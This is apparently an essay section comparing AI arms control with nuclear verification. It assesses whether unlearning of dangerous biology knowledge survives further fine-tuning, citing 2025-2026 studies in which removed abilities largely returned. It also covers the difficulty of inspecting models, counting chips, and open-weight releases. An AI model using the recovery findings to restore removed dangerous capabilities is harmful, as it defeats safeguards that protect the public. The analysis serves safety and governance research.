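### Whether a model can lose an ability

Removing one ability from a model, known as unlearning, is an attractive alternative because the owner keeps a useful model. It resembles diluting highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. But reversing dilution requires an enrichment plant, while reversing unlearning has usually taken only a little more training.

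*Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) tested whether knowledge removed from a model returns with further training, using questions about dangerous biology. One existing method reduced a model's score from 64.8 per cent to 38.9, but brief further training raised it to 61.0. The paper's own method held up better, but the score still reached 58.4 per cent after longer training. The paper calls this "substantially suppressed", which seems overstated because the score was only about six points below the original.

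Models can even regain a removed ability by accident. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that recovered some of their supposedly lost biological knowledge after training on harmless general text. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found existing removal methods "consistently easy to undo", except when removing the ability had affected the model's other performance by less than about 0.1 per cent. In those cases, the removal lasted through the same further training.

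Removal works better if developers plan for it from the start. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) treats a model that never learned the ability as the gold standard. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) came close to this by confining the unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model during its original training. Restoring the knowledge then took seven times as much further training as with an older method, the same as for a model whose training material had strictly excluded the subject. But both models did learn it in the end. Even removal that meets the gold standard only makes regaining the ability take as much training as learning it for the first time, and confining knowledge during the original training can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

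Inspectors would also have trouble confirming that the ability was gone. Most of the techniques described in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) aim to prove that a developer removed the influence of particular data. Such proof would not settle the matter, because the model may have learned the same thing from other data. Inspectors could instead test the model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher and Thiergart report, secure hardware could help show that the tested model was the one in use, but AI abilities are still advancing faster than the tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with a missile treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell apart two Soviet types that looked identical. AI has no comparable measurement for dangerous behaviour. Even a perfect test of the altered model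 would not show whether the owner had kept the original.

### The case for counting chips

Baker thinks nuclear history should encourage people who want AI treaties. He reviewed agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems failed, most famously in Iraq, and governments improved them. He argues that the main obstacles to inspecting AI chips are secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent, and that with enough preparation none would be worse than the problems governments managed with nuclear weapons. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, so they could presumably do the same for data centres.

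Baker's argument is persuasive as a defence of his intended target, a rule on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. Such training leaves the kind of traces inspectors are good at finding. The argument doesn't extend to deletion, and it gets weaker as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

Governments must also decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. He argues that in AI, each check that gives more assurance may also reveal more valuable secrets. South Africa had less of this problem because it was giving up its weapons and no longer needed the secrets of making them. American and Chinese companies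 would still be competing with each other during inspections.

Open-weight release is the objection that counting chips addresses least. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that no single owner can declare or delete all the copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for a halt and finds that most depend on restricting such releases. The nearest South African equivalent would have been giving finished bombs to thousands of strangers in many countries before inviting the IAEA to inspect sites in South Africa.

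Commercial incentives may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer, and he thinks public dependence on their products will make restraint even harder. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Uppsala University points out, so few owners would agree that their chips were weapons equipment. South Africa's bombs had no customers, and de Klerk could end the programme by signing an order. The HEU inside them did have commercial uses, and South Africa still has much of it.
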